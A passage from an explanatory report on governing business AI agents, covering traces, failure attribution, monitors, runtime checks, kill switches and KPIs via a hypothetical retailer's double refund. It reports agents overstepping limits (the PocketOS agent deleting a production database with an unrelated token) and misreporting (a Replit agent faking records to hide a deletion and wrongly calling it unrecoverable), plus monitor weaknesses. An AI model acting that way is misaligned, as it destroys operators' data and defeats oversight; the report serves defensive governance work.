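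The party under review should not hold the only copy of an agent's records. Each of the retailer's vendors holds the records of its own platform, and the developers who built the email agent may also run the central store. The retailer could send its internal auditors a copy that only they can edit. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) recommends treating a monitor's alerts as part of the audit trail, because someone could otherwise use the monitor to find failed runs and quietly drop them.

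### Customers' data in the record

An investigator needs the shopper's message and the model's output to judge whether the refund agent was right to pay. These are also the most sensitive parts of the trace. The shopper may have given her address, attached a photograph of her kitchen or mentioned that the broken grinder cut her hand. Tracing copies this information into another data store, often at another vendor, where engineers who have no access to the customer database may be able to read it.

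OpenTelemetry leaves message content out unless a company opts in, and Wang points out that the company still has to decide on retention, access and redaction. TrueFoundry offers a setting that removes inputs and outputs from exported traces but keeps token counts, times and model names. With that setting, the retailer could still see that the email agent called the refund agent twice, but not whether the refund agent had misread the returns policy.

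One compromise is to store the structure and the content separately. The retailer might keep the structure for several years and the content for 90 days, with an exception for disputed claims, and let only a few people access the content. If the hash chain contains a fingerprint of each message instead of the message itself, the retailer can delete the text without breaking the chain. The retailer should mix a random secret into each fingerprint, because otherwise anyone could work out a refund amount by hashing all 10,000 possible amounts up to $100 and comparing the results.

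### Finding the step that went wrong

A person can read the refund trace's twelve spans in a few minutes, but a team of agents working for hours can produce thousands of spans. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can find the agent and the step responsible for a failure, a task called failure attribution.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a test built from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts annotated 184 failures, marking the responsible agent and the decisive error in each. The decisive error is defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The work took the experts 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations.

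The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Going step by step worked best for finding the step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, barely above the roughly 12% expected from guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly 0%.

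Newer methods do much better. In June, *FALAT* (2026), which follows how later steps depend on earlier ones, reached a step accuracy of 46.0% on automatically generated teams of agents and 29.1% on a hand-designed team. Naagarajan and Streif put the best published results at 52% and 28%. In November, *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported relative gains of 36.59% and 13.51% over the strongest competing method on each part. The larger gain would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 55%.

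SIRCA starts from a user's complaint and works back to its cause. If a log contains no complaint, SIRCA generates one from information about how the task failed. This approach would suit retailers, which often learn of mistakes from customers.

Identifying which agent caused a failure is much easier than identifying the step where it went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.77% of failures in the hand-designed system but the right step in only 6.90%. A company that asks only which agent was at fault could identify the right agent but misunderstand its mistake, and then fix the wrong thing.

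High scores can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. Success depends on the final state of a database, so they could replay each failed run and look for an action that had put the goal out of reach. Only 66 of 596 failures contained one, and in the shop the share was about 2%. In the other failures, the agent stopped early or handed the customer to a person while the goal was still reachable. By convention, the correct answer for these runs is the step where the agent gave up, usually at the end. On the tests where these failures dominate, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading the run, and no method in the study beat it. On Who&When, the best rule of this kind scores only 16% and 12%, so the top results there seem to reflect real skill.

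Sometimes more than one step can reasonably be called the cause of a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the step where a run first went off course from the step whose correction would have saved it. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in a newer version of Who&When have several acceptable answers. In the refund trace, the decisive error is probably the email agent's decision to send the claim again. But the refund agent or the payment system could also have prevented the second payment by checking for an earlier one. Choosing among them is partly a judgement about whose job it was to prevent the mistake, which can't be determined from a trace.

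Incomplete records may explain some of the difficulty. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides full traces of 220 failed runs, and Naagarajan and Streif report that having the full record can change how well a method performs. The tests also mostly use older models, and the best current models may do better.

For now, a company could reasonably use these methods to decide which steps a person should read first. Zhang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o located the error to within five steps in 43.1% of failures in the hand-designed system. Over many failures taken together, it also correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. The results are too weak to justify blaming an agent's owner or vendor for a single failure.

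### What a trace leaves out

A span records another system's response, but not what happened afterwards. The payment system reported that it had paid the shopper, but only her bank can confirm that the money arrived. If the email agent gives customers the wrong return address, the trace shows that the emails went out, but not that ten parcels went to the wrong warehouse. The retailer would have to learn that from delivery records or complaints.

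The cause of a failure can also come before the first span in a trace. The technology news site The Stack reports that in 2025 Amazon's Kiro coding agent wiped and rebuilt a live system, which interrupted a service in China for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access, because an engineer had given the agent overly broad permissions. A trace of the agent's task would not normally include that decision.

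When an agent skips an action it should have taken, the trace has no span for it. The refund agent never checked whether the retailer had already paid the claim, and its trace doesn't show the omission. To find it, an investigator needs a separate statement of what the agent should have done, such as a rule that a check must come before every payment. Software can then search the traces for payments with no check before them. Jiang and colleagues include missing actions among the possible causes of a failure, but their method relies on a language model to infer what the agent should have done.

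Omissions often raise no error, so a company may not know to look for them. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model to judge whether runs had succeeded, it called 99% of them failures, and its confidence scores ranked the runs no better than chance. They had more success with a detector that reads the agent's activations, the numbers inside its model as it runs. But if 1% of runs fail and the detector wrongly flags 10% of the successful ones, only 6% of its alerts are real. At 200 claims a day, the retailer would get about 21 alerts, roughly one of them real. A company that rents its model over the internet also usually can't read the activations.

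An agent's reasons for acting are even harder to recover. Many systems record the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and Yu wants the audit trail to include it to show why an agent acted. This reasoning can give investigators useful leads, but it may leave out what actually determined the action. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a model wrote less about taking shortcuts but did not necessarily take fewer of them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

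An agent's account of its own actions can also be wrong. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, which builds software from plain-language instructions. According to The Stack, the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system, and generated fake user records to hide its mistake. A trace could show that the agent created the records, but hardly that it did so to hide something. Lemkin wrote at the time that the agent had also said the database was impossible to restore, but he restored it by hand within a couple of hours. He had to try the backup to find out that it worked, because even a perfect trace of the deletion would not have shown him that.

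## Stopping an agent: watching from outside and checking each action

A trace can show the kitchen-equipment retailer how its agents paid $80 twice for one coffee grinder, but by the time anyone reads it, the money has gone. The retailer needs a control that can block the second payment before the payment system carries it out, and a way to reverse the payment if it has already gone through.

### Seeing, blocking and undoing

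Vendors use words such as "control" and "stop" for several different capabilities. After the second refund is made, a monitor reads the record and alerts someone at the retailer. A blocking check holds the refund request, tests it against a rule and can refuse it before any money moves. Rollback undoes an action by returning a system to its earlier state. A product can offer one of these without the others.

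Some actions are easier to undo than others. The retailer can restore a deleted product page from a copy within minutes. It can ask the shopper to return $80, but she may refuse. It can't take back an email that contained another customer's address.

A kill switch stops a whole agent, but it doesn't undo the action that set off the alarm, and it can leave work half done. If an administrator stops the refund agent just after it makes a payment, the shopper has her money, but the email agent gets no answer and may tell her that the claim failed. The retailer therefore also needs a procedure for unfinished claims.

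### The arithmetic of delay

A monitor is out of band if it reads records from outside and cannot itself block an action. While it detects a fault and someone responds, the agent keeps working. The number of actions the agent completes before it stops is

N = r × (d + s)

where r is the number of actions per minute, d is the number of minutes until detection, and s is the number of minutes from detection until the agent stops. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute, with 5 minutes to detect the fault and 10 to respond, completes 20 × (5 + 10) = 300 actions first. If each action were a wrongful $80 refund, the retailer would lose $24,000.

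Faster detection helps only a little if the response stays slow. If detection takes one minute instead of five, the agent still takes 220 actions before it is stopped. Limiting the agent to five actions a minute would reduce the total to 75, even if detection still took five minutes.

At 200 claims a day, the refund agent settles about two claims in 15 minutes, so a short delay in stopping it costs the retailer little. Slow detection is a bigger danger. If 1% of claims lead to an extra $80 payment and the retailer notices only when it closes its quarterly accounts, it loses about $14,400 in 90 days. A faster stop button would barely reduce that loss, and it wouldn't help when a single action causes all the damage at once.

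### Where the control sits

A control is in the path if every action must pass through it before taking effect. The agent's own platform is a natural place for one because its software carries out the model's tool calls, can hold them, and has access to the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. But a control inside Agentforce, for example, covers only Agentforce agents. A gateway can cover several platforms, but only for calls that go through it. An out-of-band monitor is usually the easiest to connect to many platforms, but it cannot stop an agent itself and can at most send the platform a stop request.

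Dataiku Agent Management is out of band. Dataiku says the product is not in the traffic path between agents and users, and that runtime controls stay with each agent's platform. Agent Management can stop agents only on "select platforms", which Dataiku does not name in its public answers, so the retailer would have to ask about Agentforce, Databricks and Bedrock separately. A different Dataiku product, the LLM Mesh, is the gateway for agents built in Dataiku.

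Microsoft's enforcement is strongest for agents built with its own tools. When an agent built in Copilot Studio is about to use a tool, Microsoft's security product Defender can allow or block the action (Microsoft, 2026). Companies can also connect another monitoring system, which receives the user's prompt, the chat history, the tool and its input values. If that system doesn't answer within one second, the agent treats the action as approved. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports the same time limit and default approval for Defender.

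A check with this default fails open, meaning that actions go ahead when the check breaks down. If an agent takes 20 actions a minute and 0.5% of the check's answers arrive late, six actions an hour go unchecked. A check that fails closed blocks actions until it works again. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that failing closed is the only acceptable default where regulation demands guarantees. However, refunds then stop whenever the check does. The retailer could reasonably let order lookups fail open and make payments fail closed.

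Microsoft can also block some actions by agents from other vendors. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code have hooks, points where an outside program can inspect the next action. Microsoft uses these hooks to check tool calls before they run. Trent's *Runtime Protection for Agents* describes a similar check on Microsoft's tooling servers, which act as a gateway for any tool a company registers there. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365* lists support for third-party agents in general. That support probably depends on hooks or the gateway, so Defender may be unable to block a payment that the retailer's Agentforce agent sends straight to the payment system.

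Microsoft has less power over the agents that it copies into its registry from Amazon, Google, Salesforce and Databricks, because it offers only the actions that each platform's programming interface supports. In May, Microsoft (2026) promised that administrators would "soon" be able to start, stop and delete Amazon and Google agents. The permissions it requests on those two platforms include deleting an agent but not pausing one. Deletion is a poor emergency stop because it can destroy the configuration that an investigator would want to examine.

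Even on Microsoft's own platforms, an administrator has to know what each button does. For agents built in Foundry, Microsoft distinguishes three actions:

- Block hides the agent from users of Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the agent keeps working everywhere else.
- Stop takes away the agent's computing capacity, so that it is unavailable everywhere until someone restarts it.
- Delete removes the agent permanently.

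Stop works only on published agents, and it affects every company that uses the agent. Microsoft's AI Administrator role doesn't include the right to use it, so someone with that role must first find the agent's owner or a more senior administrator, which adds to the response time in the formula. If an agent is misbehaving but poses no security risk, Microsoft advises contacting its owners before stopping it, unless the behaviour is actively harmful.

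A company can instead cut off an agent's access. Guidance copied in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025) recommends sign-in policies that prevent agent identities from authenticating. Blocking authentication, like disabling an Entra identity, may not stop the refund agent's payments.

### Why permission checks miss some violations

Most permission checks evaluate one action at a time. A rule that lets the refund agent pay up to $100 allows the payment even if the retailer has already paid the claim. Kaptein and colleagues argue that many of the violations companies care about depend on a sequence of actions. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential database and to email outsiders, but sending an email after reading the database could leak the data.

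They describe an agent's work on a task as a path, P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). Each step s has a type, an input and an output. The type can be a call to a language model, a call to a tool or a handover to another agent. A policy is a function that the company's software evaluates before the next step:

π(A, Pᵢ, s′, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, Pᵢ is the path up to step i, and s′ is the action the agent proposes. Σ is a shared record of facts about all the company's agents, such as which agents have read which kinds of data. The result is the probability that s′ would violate the policy. The inputs don't include the output of s′, because the action hasn't happened yet.

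Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only A and the type of s′, returning 0 if the agent may take that type of action and 1 if it may not. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes a violation less likely, but it is not a policy in this sense because nothing blocks the action if the agent proposes it anyway.

Kaptein and colleagues require a policy to give the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can repeat a decision later. Instead of rereading the whole path each time, the software can keep a few running values, such as the number of steps so far and whether a person has approved the task.

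A company will usually have many policies. The software combines their results into one score, the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₘ)

Depending on the score, it lets the action through, pauses the agent, or blocks the action and ends the task. If ten policies each return 0.1, the combined score is 0.65, so mild concerns can add up to block an action that no single policy would block. The formula also assumes that the violations are independent, so two policies that respond to the same leak would count it twice.

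The company sets the thresholds so that its agents do as much useful work as possible while expected violations stay within a fixed limit. If useful work didn't count, software that blocked every action would score perfectly.

The paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing software of this kind. Kyvvu's scores are severity ratings, not probabilities, because there aren't yet enough labelled records to convert them. Most practical policies are yes-or-no rules, which makes this limitation less important. A more serious limitation is that an agent that can write and run its own code may be able to use a tool without going through the check. If a bought agent exposes only its logs, a company can apply these policies only after the agent has acted.

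### Two hundred lookups and five emails

Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* gives two examples of why both the path and the shared record are necessary. In one, a support agent with permission to read individual customer records reads 200 of them in separate queries and compiles them into a database. Each query complies with the rules, but together they amount to a bulk export that no user has permission to make.

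A policy over paths could return 1 if s′ reads a customer's record and Pᵢ already contains the records of 50 other customers. The agent would get 50 records, and the check would refuse the next lookup. If the agent made each lookup in a separate task, each path would contain only one record, so the software would have to keep the count in Σ. But with a daily count, an agent that properly serves 200 customers a day would reach the same limit. It may work better to allow the lookups and block the step that writes more than 50 customers' details into one file.

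In the other example, company policy allows one message per customer per day. Five agents, each responsible for a different product line, email the same customer on the same day. No agent's path contains more than one email, so no policy that uses only the path can detect the violation. The policy must use Σ and return 1 if s′ contacts a customer whom any agent has already contacted that day.

This can still fail if the agents act at the same time. All five checks might find no earlier contact, and all five emails would go out. Kyvvu's shared record has this weakness in rare cases, because updates from one agent take a moment to reach the others. To prevent duplicate emails, the software has to check the record and reserve the day's contact in a single operation, so that every later check finds the reservation.

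The same design would have caught the double refund. The first payment belonged to an earlier call, so a check on the second call's path alone could have missed it, but a shared list of paid claims would have included it. Forrester describes vendors that accept only one payment per invoice number, which also stops an agent from splitting a $5,000 payment into five to get around a $1,000 cap.

Vendors are trying other approaches too. Some products plan the work themselves and give the agent one approved step at a time, which Forrester says reduces the agent to "a glorified function call". Others check the agent's whole plan before it starts, which works only if the agent keeps to the plan. A few monitor a run and end it when the agent departs from its usual behaviour. Forrester considers its test cases unsolved so far. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) similarly concluded in *The CASE Framework*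 that none of the 22 tools they reviewed fully covered the problems that arise when agents interact. They judged the tools against their own framework, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

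The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it found a mismatched credential. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to the rest of Railway's programming interface. The agent sent one deletion request, and Railway's interface carried it out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, which customers were using.

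According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then, his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps.

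Railway recovered the data. Crane announced this on 27 April, three days after the deletion, in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, confirms that the customer has all its data back. It explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. IANS still described the data gaps as continuing on 4 May, so readers may find accounts that overstate the permanent loss.

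The two companies disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane writes that they could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make this option obvious. These limits restrict where a token works more than what it can do, so a token for managing domains in production could probably still have deleted storage there.

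The table considers whether each control would have helped.

| Control | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Registry entry with a named owner | None on the deletion |
| Trace | Useful only for reconstructing events afterwards |
| Instructions to the agent | None; by Crane's account, the agent already had a rule against destructive commands |
| Out-of-band monitor with a kill switch | None; one request did the damage in nine seconds |
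| Check on tool calls inside Cursor | Could have blocked the request, if it recognised a deletion inside a general-purpose command |
| Gateway | Effective only if the network also blocked direct requests to Railway |
| Policy over the path | Could have flagged a credential from a file unrelated to the task |
| Token limited to staging or to domain changes | Would have prevented the deletion |
| Confirmation that the agent can't give itself | Would probably have prevented it, if the person checked which volume was at stake |
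| Delayed deletion | Would have let Crane cancel it |
| Backups stored elsewhere | Would have limited the loss; Railway's off-site copies eventually did |

The most reliable controls were in the system that held the data, and they would have worked whichever agent sent the request. Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when a person made them in its dashboard, but not when a program made them through its API. It now delays both. IANS's experts recommend limiting actions according to how much damage they could do, because even a routine task can lead to a destructive action.

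### What incident catalogues show

PocketOS is a single case that attracted a lot of attention. Catalogues of incidents cover more cases, but neither of the two largest recent ones is a random sample.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates, then removed 115 by merging duplicates. Each record needed a retrievable source and a supporting quotation. Only 184 records involve actual harm, because the registry also includes researchers' demonstrations and newly found vulnerabilities. Of the 92 records with no attacker, 87 involved harm.

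In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (November 2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues catalogued incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They used AI agents to search the web and compare each report with the most detailed source available. They verified 244 of 253 reports and kept the 199 that they could reproduce without training a model and in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm. Of these, 89 were researchers' demonstrations, 28 came from developers' own evaluations and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports. The other 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of those had no attacker.

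That is 86% of the harmful cases. The comparable share in the Agent Incident Registry is much lower, at 42%. Among its records of generative AI systems in which the agent itself acted, 81 involve harm, and 34 of those had no attacker. The gap probably comes largely from what each team included. Wang and colleagues counted attack campaigns separately and left out agents with malicious owners, while the registry starts three years earlier. Some of their labels are also uncertain. When a language model relabelled the 72 cases without seeing the first labels, it agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them.

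Neither percentage is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without trouble. Companies may not report embarrassing mistakes, while security researchers publish the weaknesses they find. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

Still, both catalogues contain many harmful cases with no attacker. This matters when a company chooses a control, because many products look for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Microsoft, for example, says that Defender blocks a tool call when it detects a suspicious prompt. At PocketOS there was no malicious prompt. Of the 72 harmful cases that Wang and colleagues list, only 2 were prompt injection. In 23 the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, and in 21 it had the authority to do something drastic without a check.

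### Who should run the central layer

A company can buy its central layer from an independent supplier or from a vendor that also sells an agent platform. An independent product can treat every platform alike, and its supplier has less reason to be lenient with one vendor's agents. Dataiku has its own agent platform, so it is not entirely independent.

Platform vendors can control agents more directly than independent suppliers can. Microsoft can hold a Copilot Studio agent's tool call because it runs the software that carries out the call. Forrester says the largest cloud companies already run the identity systems that decide what accounts may access, and that independent suppliers can't match this integration. An independent product often has to work through the platform vendor's controls. For example, Rencore's *Automation actions for Microsoft Agent 365* lists actions such as blocking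 an unapproved agent on company computers, which Rencore's product carries out through Microsoft's device-management service. If Microsoft restricted access to that service, Rencore's customers would lose the actions that depend on it.

This argument for platform vendors is strongest for a company that builds most of its agents on one vendor's platform. The retailer uses Agentforce, Databricks and Bedrock, so Microsoft would depend on other vendors' interfaces about as much as Dataiku does. Forrester also points out that identity controls restrict what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. For example, the refund agent was authorized to use the payment system when it paid the shopper twice.

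Forrester finds that no single vendor covers everything and recommends combining controls. The retailer could use a central product for the registry, traces and alerts, and turn on whatever checks each platform offers. It should put its strictest limits in the payment system, which all refunds have to pass through. That system should allow one refund per claim, no refund above $100, and a daily total of perhaps $20,000 across all agents. A separate cap for each agent would let several of them together exceed that total. On a normal day, 200 refunds of $80 come to $16,000, so the daily limit would rarely delay an honest claim. It would also have stopped the runaway agent in the earlier calculation before it paid out $24,000.

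## Measuring agents against business KPIs

Limits in the payment system can stop the kitchen-equipment retailer from paying a claim twice, but they don't show whether its refund agent is worth running. The retailer needs KPIs to judge that, and it has to know what each number on a dashboard measures.

### Four kinds of number

Dashboards for AI agents mix four kinds of metrics. Activity metrics show how much an agent runs and how many people use it. Technical health metrics cover errors, delays and similar faults. Task quality metrics show whether the agent did the job correctly, and business outcome metrics show what the company gained or lost.

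| Kind | Examples for the refund agent | Where the data comes from | The double refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Runs, active users | Traces | Two runs |
| Technical health | Errors, response time | Traces | Two payments without an error, and a timeout in the email agent |
| Task quality | Share of claims settled correctly | Traces, plus the returns policy, payment records or a grader | One payment too many |
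| Business outcome | Repeat contacts, losses, margin | Customer-service and accounting systems | $80 lost |

A good score on one kind of measure is weak evidence of a good score on another. A shopper who receives $160 for an $80 grinder is unlikely to complain and might well give the agent five stars despite the overpayment. AWS recommends separating operational, quality, efficiency and business measures and weighting them differently for different jobs.

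Some product definitions blur these lines. In April 2026, Microsoft defined Agent 365's "exception rate" as the percentage of sessions that finished without errors, "meaning the agent finished the intended task". A high exception rate was therefore good, which few dashboard readers would guess. The definition also treats the absence of an error as proof that the agent finished its task, so it would count the refund agent's task as finished twice.

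The term "resolved" can also mislead. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft counts a session as resolved if the user confirms it, or if the user doesn't reply and the agent's logic infers success. A session may therefore count as resolved even though the shopper gave up. First-contact resolution is stricter because it requires that the customer not come back within seven days, but a shopper whose refund never arrives may wait longer than that before writing again. If another vendor counts only confirmed resolutions, the retailer can't compare the two vendors' rates.

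### What the products compute

Dataiku Agent Management uses traces to count each agent's daily, weekly and monthly users and to calculate its cost, converting tokens into dollars with a price table that the customer can adjust. Dataiku says it tracks these figures "against your KPIs", but in its public answers it lists only metrics "like usage, cost, and performance" as coming from traces. A KPI such as refund losses would have to come from the retailer's own systems, because no agent platform's trace contains it.

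Microsoft's Business Analytics goes further, but its figures for value are estimates. Microsoft (2026) released it to early-access customers on 17 November, with figures for the value of agents due in December. It sorts AI activity into more than 6,000 kinds of work and shows cost, users and "assisted hours" for each. For each task it counts as successfully completed, it combines the typical time for such a task with an estimate of AI's contribution, then converts the hours into dollars. The typical times and wages draw on US government statistics and LinkedIn data, and customers can change the assumptions. The method doesn't measure how long the work took before the company used the agent. If the software counted the second coffee grinder payment as a successfully completed task, the payment would raise the agent's estimated value even though the retailer lost money on it.

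For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft publishes an exact formula:

assisted hours = (R + W) × 6 ÷ 60

R is the number of times the agent cited a document, and W is a weighted count of the sessions in which it cited none. In W, a resolved session counts as 1 and an escalated or abandoned session counts as 0.7. Each unit is worth six minutes by default, and each hour is worth $72.

Microsoft's example is a customer-service agent with 10,000 sessions a month. The agent cites two documents in each of half the sessions, so R is 10,000. Of the other 5,000 sessions, 3,000 end in a resolution and 2,000 don't, so W is 4,400. The resulting estimate is 1,440 hours, or $103,680 a month. If all 5,000 sessions without a citation had failed, the estimate would drop only to $97,200. If the agent had cited three documents instead of two in each session with citations, the estimate would rise to $139,680,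 even if no customer got a better answer.

A separate formula estimates the time saved by agents that work without a user. In Microsoft's invoice example, an agent that processes 10,000 invoices saves 5,067 hours a month, or about half an hour per invoice. The example appears to count some time twice. The formula includes a generic saving for successful sessions without actions, but the example applies it to 8,500 invoices even though every invoice also has five actions. If a company's clerks used to take ten minutes per invoice, it could save at most about 1,670 hours a month.

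Microsoft warns against a "time-savings trap", in which a company claims value from theoretical time savings alone. It recommends evidence that links use of the agent to operating measures, and those measures to business results. According to its reference list, the agent doesn't produce those results directly. A company has to take them from sales, accounting or procurement records and join them to the agent's data. The claim number that connects the retailer's traces can also link the results to the agent's data if the customer-service system records it.

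### Judging whether the work was right

Task quality is the hardest of the four to measure at scale, because someone or something has to decide what the right answer was.

The most direct method is to have people grade a sample of the agent's decisions. Two employees could each decide a claim under the returns policy, without seeing the agent's decision, and then compare their answers with it. The sample has to be random, because a sample of complaints would leave out overpaid shoppers. It also has to be large if errors are rare. If 1% of claims lead to a double payment, a random sample of 50 claims has about a 60% chance of containing none.

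A program can check every claim against system records each night and list any claim with two payments, any refund larger than the order price, and any return after the deadline. These checks cost little to run and give the same result each time, but, like a trace, they can't show whether the coffee grinder was broken.

A language model can also act as the judge, scoring a conversation against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Microsoft uses such a judge to score whether the documents an agent cited support its answer. Copilot Studio also lets developers describe up to three measures of their own in plain language and scores a sample of sessions on them. Dataiku's *Agent Evaluation* describes a tool that scores both an agent's answer and the tool calls that led to it, but Dataiku sells the tool as part of a separate add-on.

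Research on using language models as judges has produced mixed results. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better. It agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, although it tended to favour longer answers and its choice could change when the answers were swapped. Those comparisons were largely matters of preference. In *JudgeBench* (2024), Tan, Zhuang and colleagues used difficult pairs in which one answer was objectively wrong, and GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing.

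A capable model failed when Naagarajan and Streif asked it to judge agents' runs. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger and probably make better judges, but they can still fail at a particular job, so a company has to test its judge on its own cases.

Simple agreement is a poor test. If the refund agent settles 90% of claims correctly, a judge that approves everything agrees with the human graders 90% of the time. The retailer needs two rates: s, the share of correct decisions that the judge approves, and f, the share of wrong decisions that it also approves. If q is the agent's true quality, the judge's average score is

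m = q × s + (1 − q) × f

Suppose the judge approves 95% of correct decisions (s) and 40% of wrong ones (f). If the agent's true quality (q) falls from 90% to 80%, the share of wrong decisions doubles, but the judge's score (m) falls only 5.5 points, from 89.5% to 84%. The retailer can recover the true figure with q = (m − f) ÷ (s − f) if it has good estimates of s and f. At 90% quality, a random sample of 200 claims would contain only about 20 wrong decisions, so the graders should look for more of them to estimate f. They should also re-estimate s and f when the judge's model changes.

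### Comparing agents that get different work

Suppose the retailer tries a second refund agent from another vendor. Agent A handles the general inbox, while agent B receives mostly disputed claims. After 1,000 claims each, the dashboard shows that A resolved 85% and B resolved 59%.

| | Easy claims | Hard claims | All claims | At an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 85% | 65% |
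| Agent B | 190 of 200 (95%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 59% | 72.5% |

B did better on both kinds of claim. It has the lower total only because 80% of its claims were hard, against 10% of A's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The remedy, case-mix adjustment, is to calculate what each agent would score on the same mix:

adjusted rate = w × (rate on easy claims) + (1 − w) × (rate on hard claims)

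Here w is the share of easy claims in the mix. At an equal mix, A scores 65% and B scores 72.5%. The retailer should normally use the mix it expects the winner to handle. If 70% of its claims are easy, A scores 75% and B scores 81.5%. B leads at every mix because it leads on both kinds of claim. If A had been better on easy claims, the choice would depend on the mix, and the retailer might do best to keep both agents and send each the claims it handles better.

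The adjusted figures are less certain than they may look. A's rate on hard claims comes from only 100 cases. The 95% confidence interval for B's lead on hard claims runs from about zero to 20 points, so the lead could just barely be due to chance. B's lead on easy claims is smaller, at five points, but better established.

The retailer also has to define "hard" from facts it knows when a claim arrives, such as the price, the age of the order and whether there is a photograph. If the label depends on what happened later, an agent's own failures can make its claims look hard. Even with a careful label, B's hard claims may be harder than A's. The cleanest solution is to send claims to the two agents at random, which gives them nearly equal mixes of claims without any adjustment.

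### Repeated runs and the cost of repairs

An average also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. If an agent settles a claim correctly 90% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance that it settles the same claim correctly eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Real runs are rarely independent. The agent might always get nine claims in ten right and always fail the tenth, for example because that shopper wrote in Portuguese. Its average and the share of claims it gets right all eight times would then both be 90%. In most cases that share will fall somewhere between 90% and the 43% expected from independent runs. The retailer can measure it by running a set of old claims eight times each in a copy of its systems. Failures that always fall on the same claims suggest a gap in the agent's instructions or tools, and the retailer can send those claims to an employee. Scattered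 failures are harder to manage because nobody can predict which claim will go wrong, and two shoppers with the same complaint may get different answers.

Errors also accumulate along a chain of agents. If the email agent, the fraud agent and the refund agent each did their part correctly 90% of the time, independently of one another, about 73% of claims would be handled correctly from start to finish.

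What a failure costs depends on who catches it. A fuller cost per claim is

C = a + e × h + x × L

where a is the cost of running the agent, e is the share of claims it hands to an employee, h is what the employee's work costs, x is the share it gets wrong without anyone noticing in time, and L is the average loss on those.

Suppose that, at an equal mix of claims, A costs $0.20 per claim to run and B costs $0.80, and both hand every claim they can't resolve to an employee. If the employee costs $6 for each claim handed over, the average total cost per claim is $2.30 with A and $2.45 with B, so the less capable agent is slightly cheaper. If the employee costs more than $8, B is cheaper. If A also makes an extra $80 payment on 1% of claims, that adds an average of $0.80 per claim, four times what A costs to run, and B is cheaper in both cases.

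A dashboard that tracks only token costs shows only the term a. The retailer would find the other terms in its payroll and payment records. Microsoft's definition of cost per transaction includes rework, and Microsoft advises companies to record this cost before they build the agent, while they can still measure the old process.

### Whether the agent caused the change

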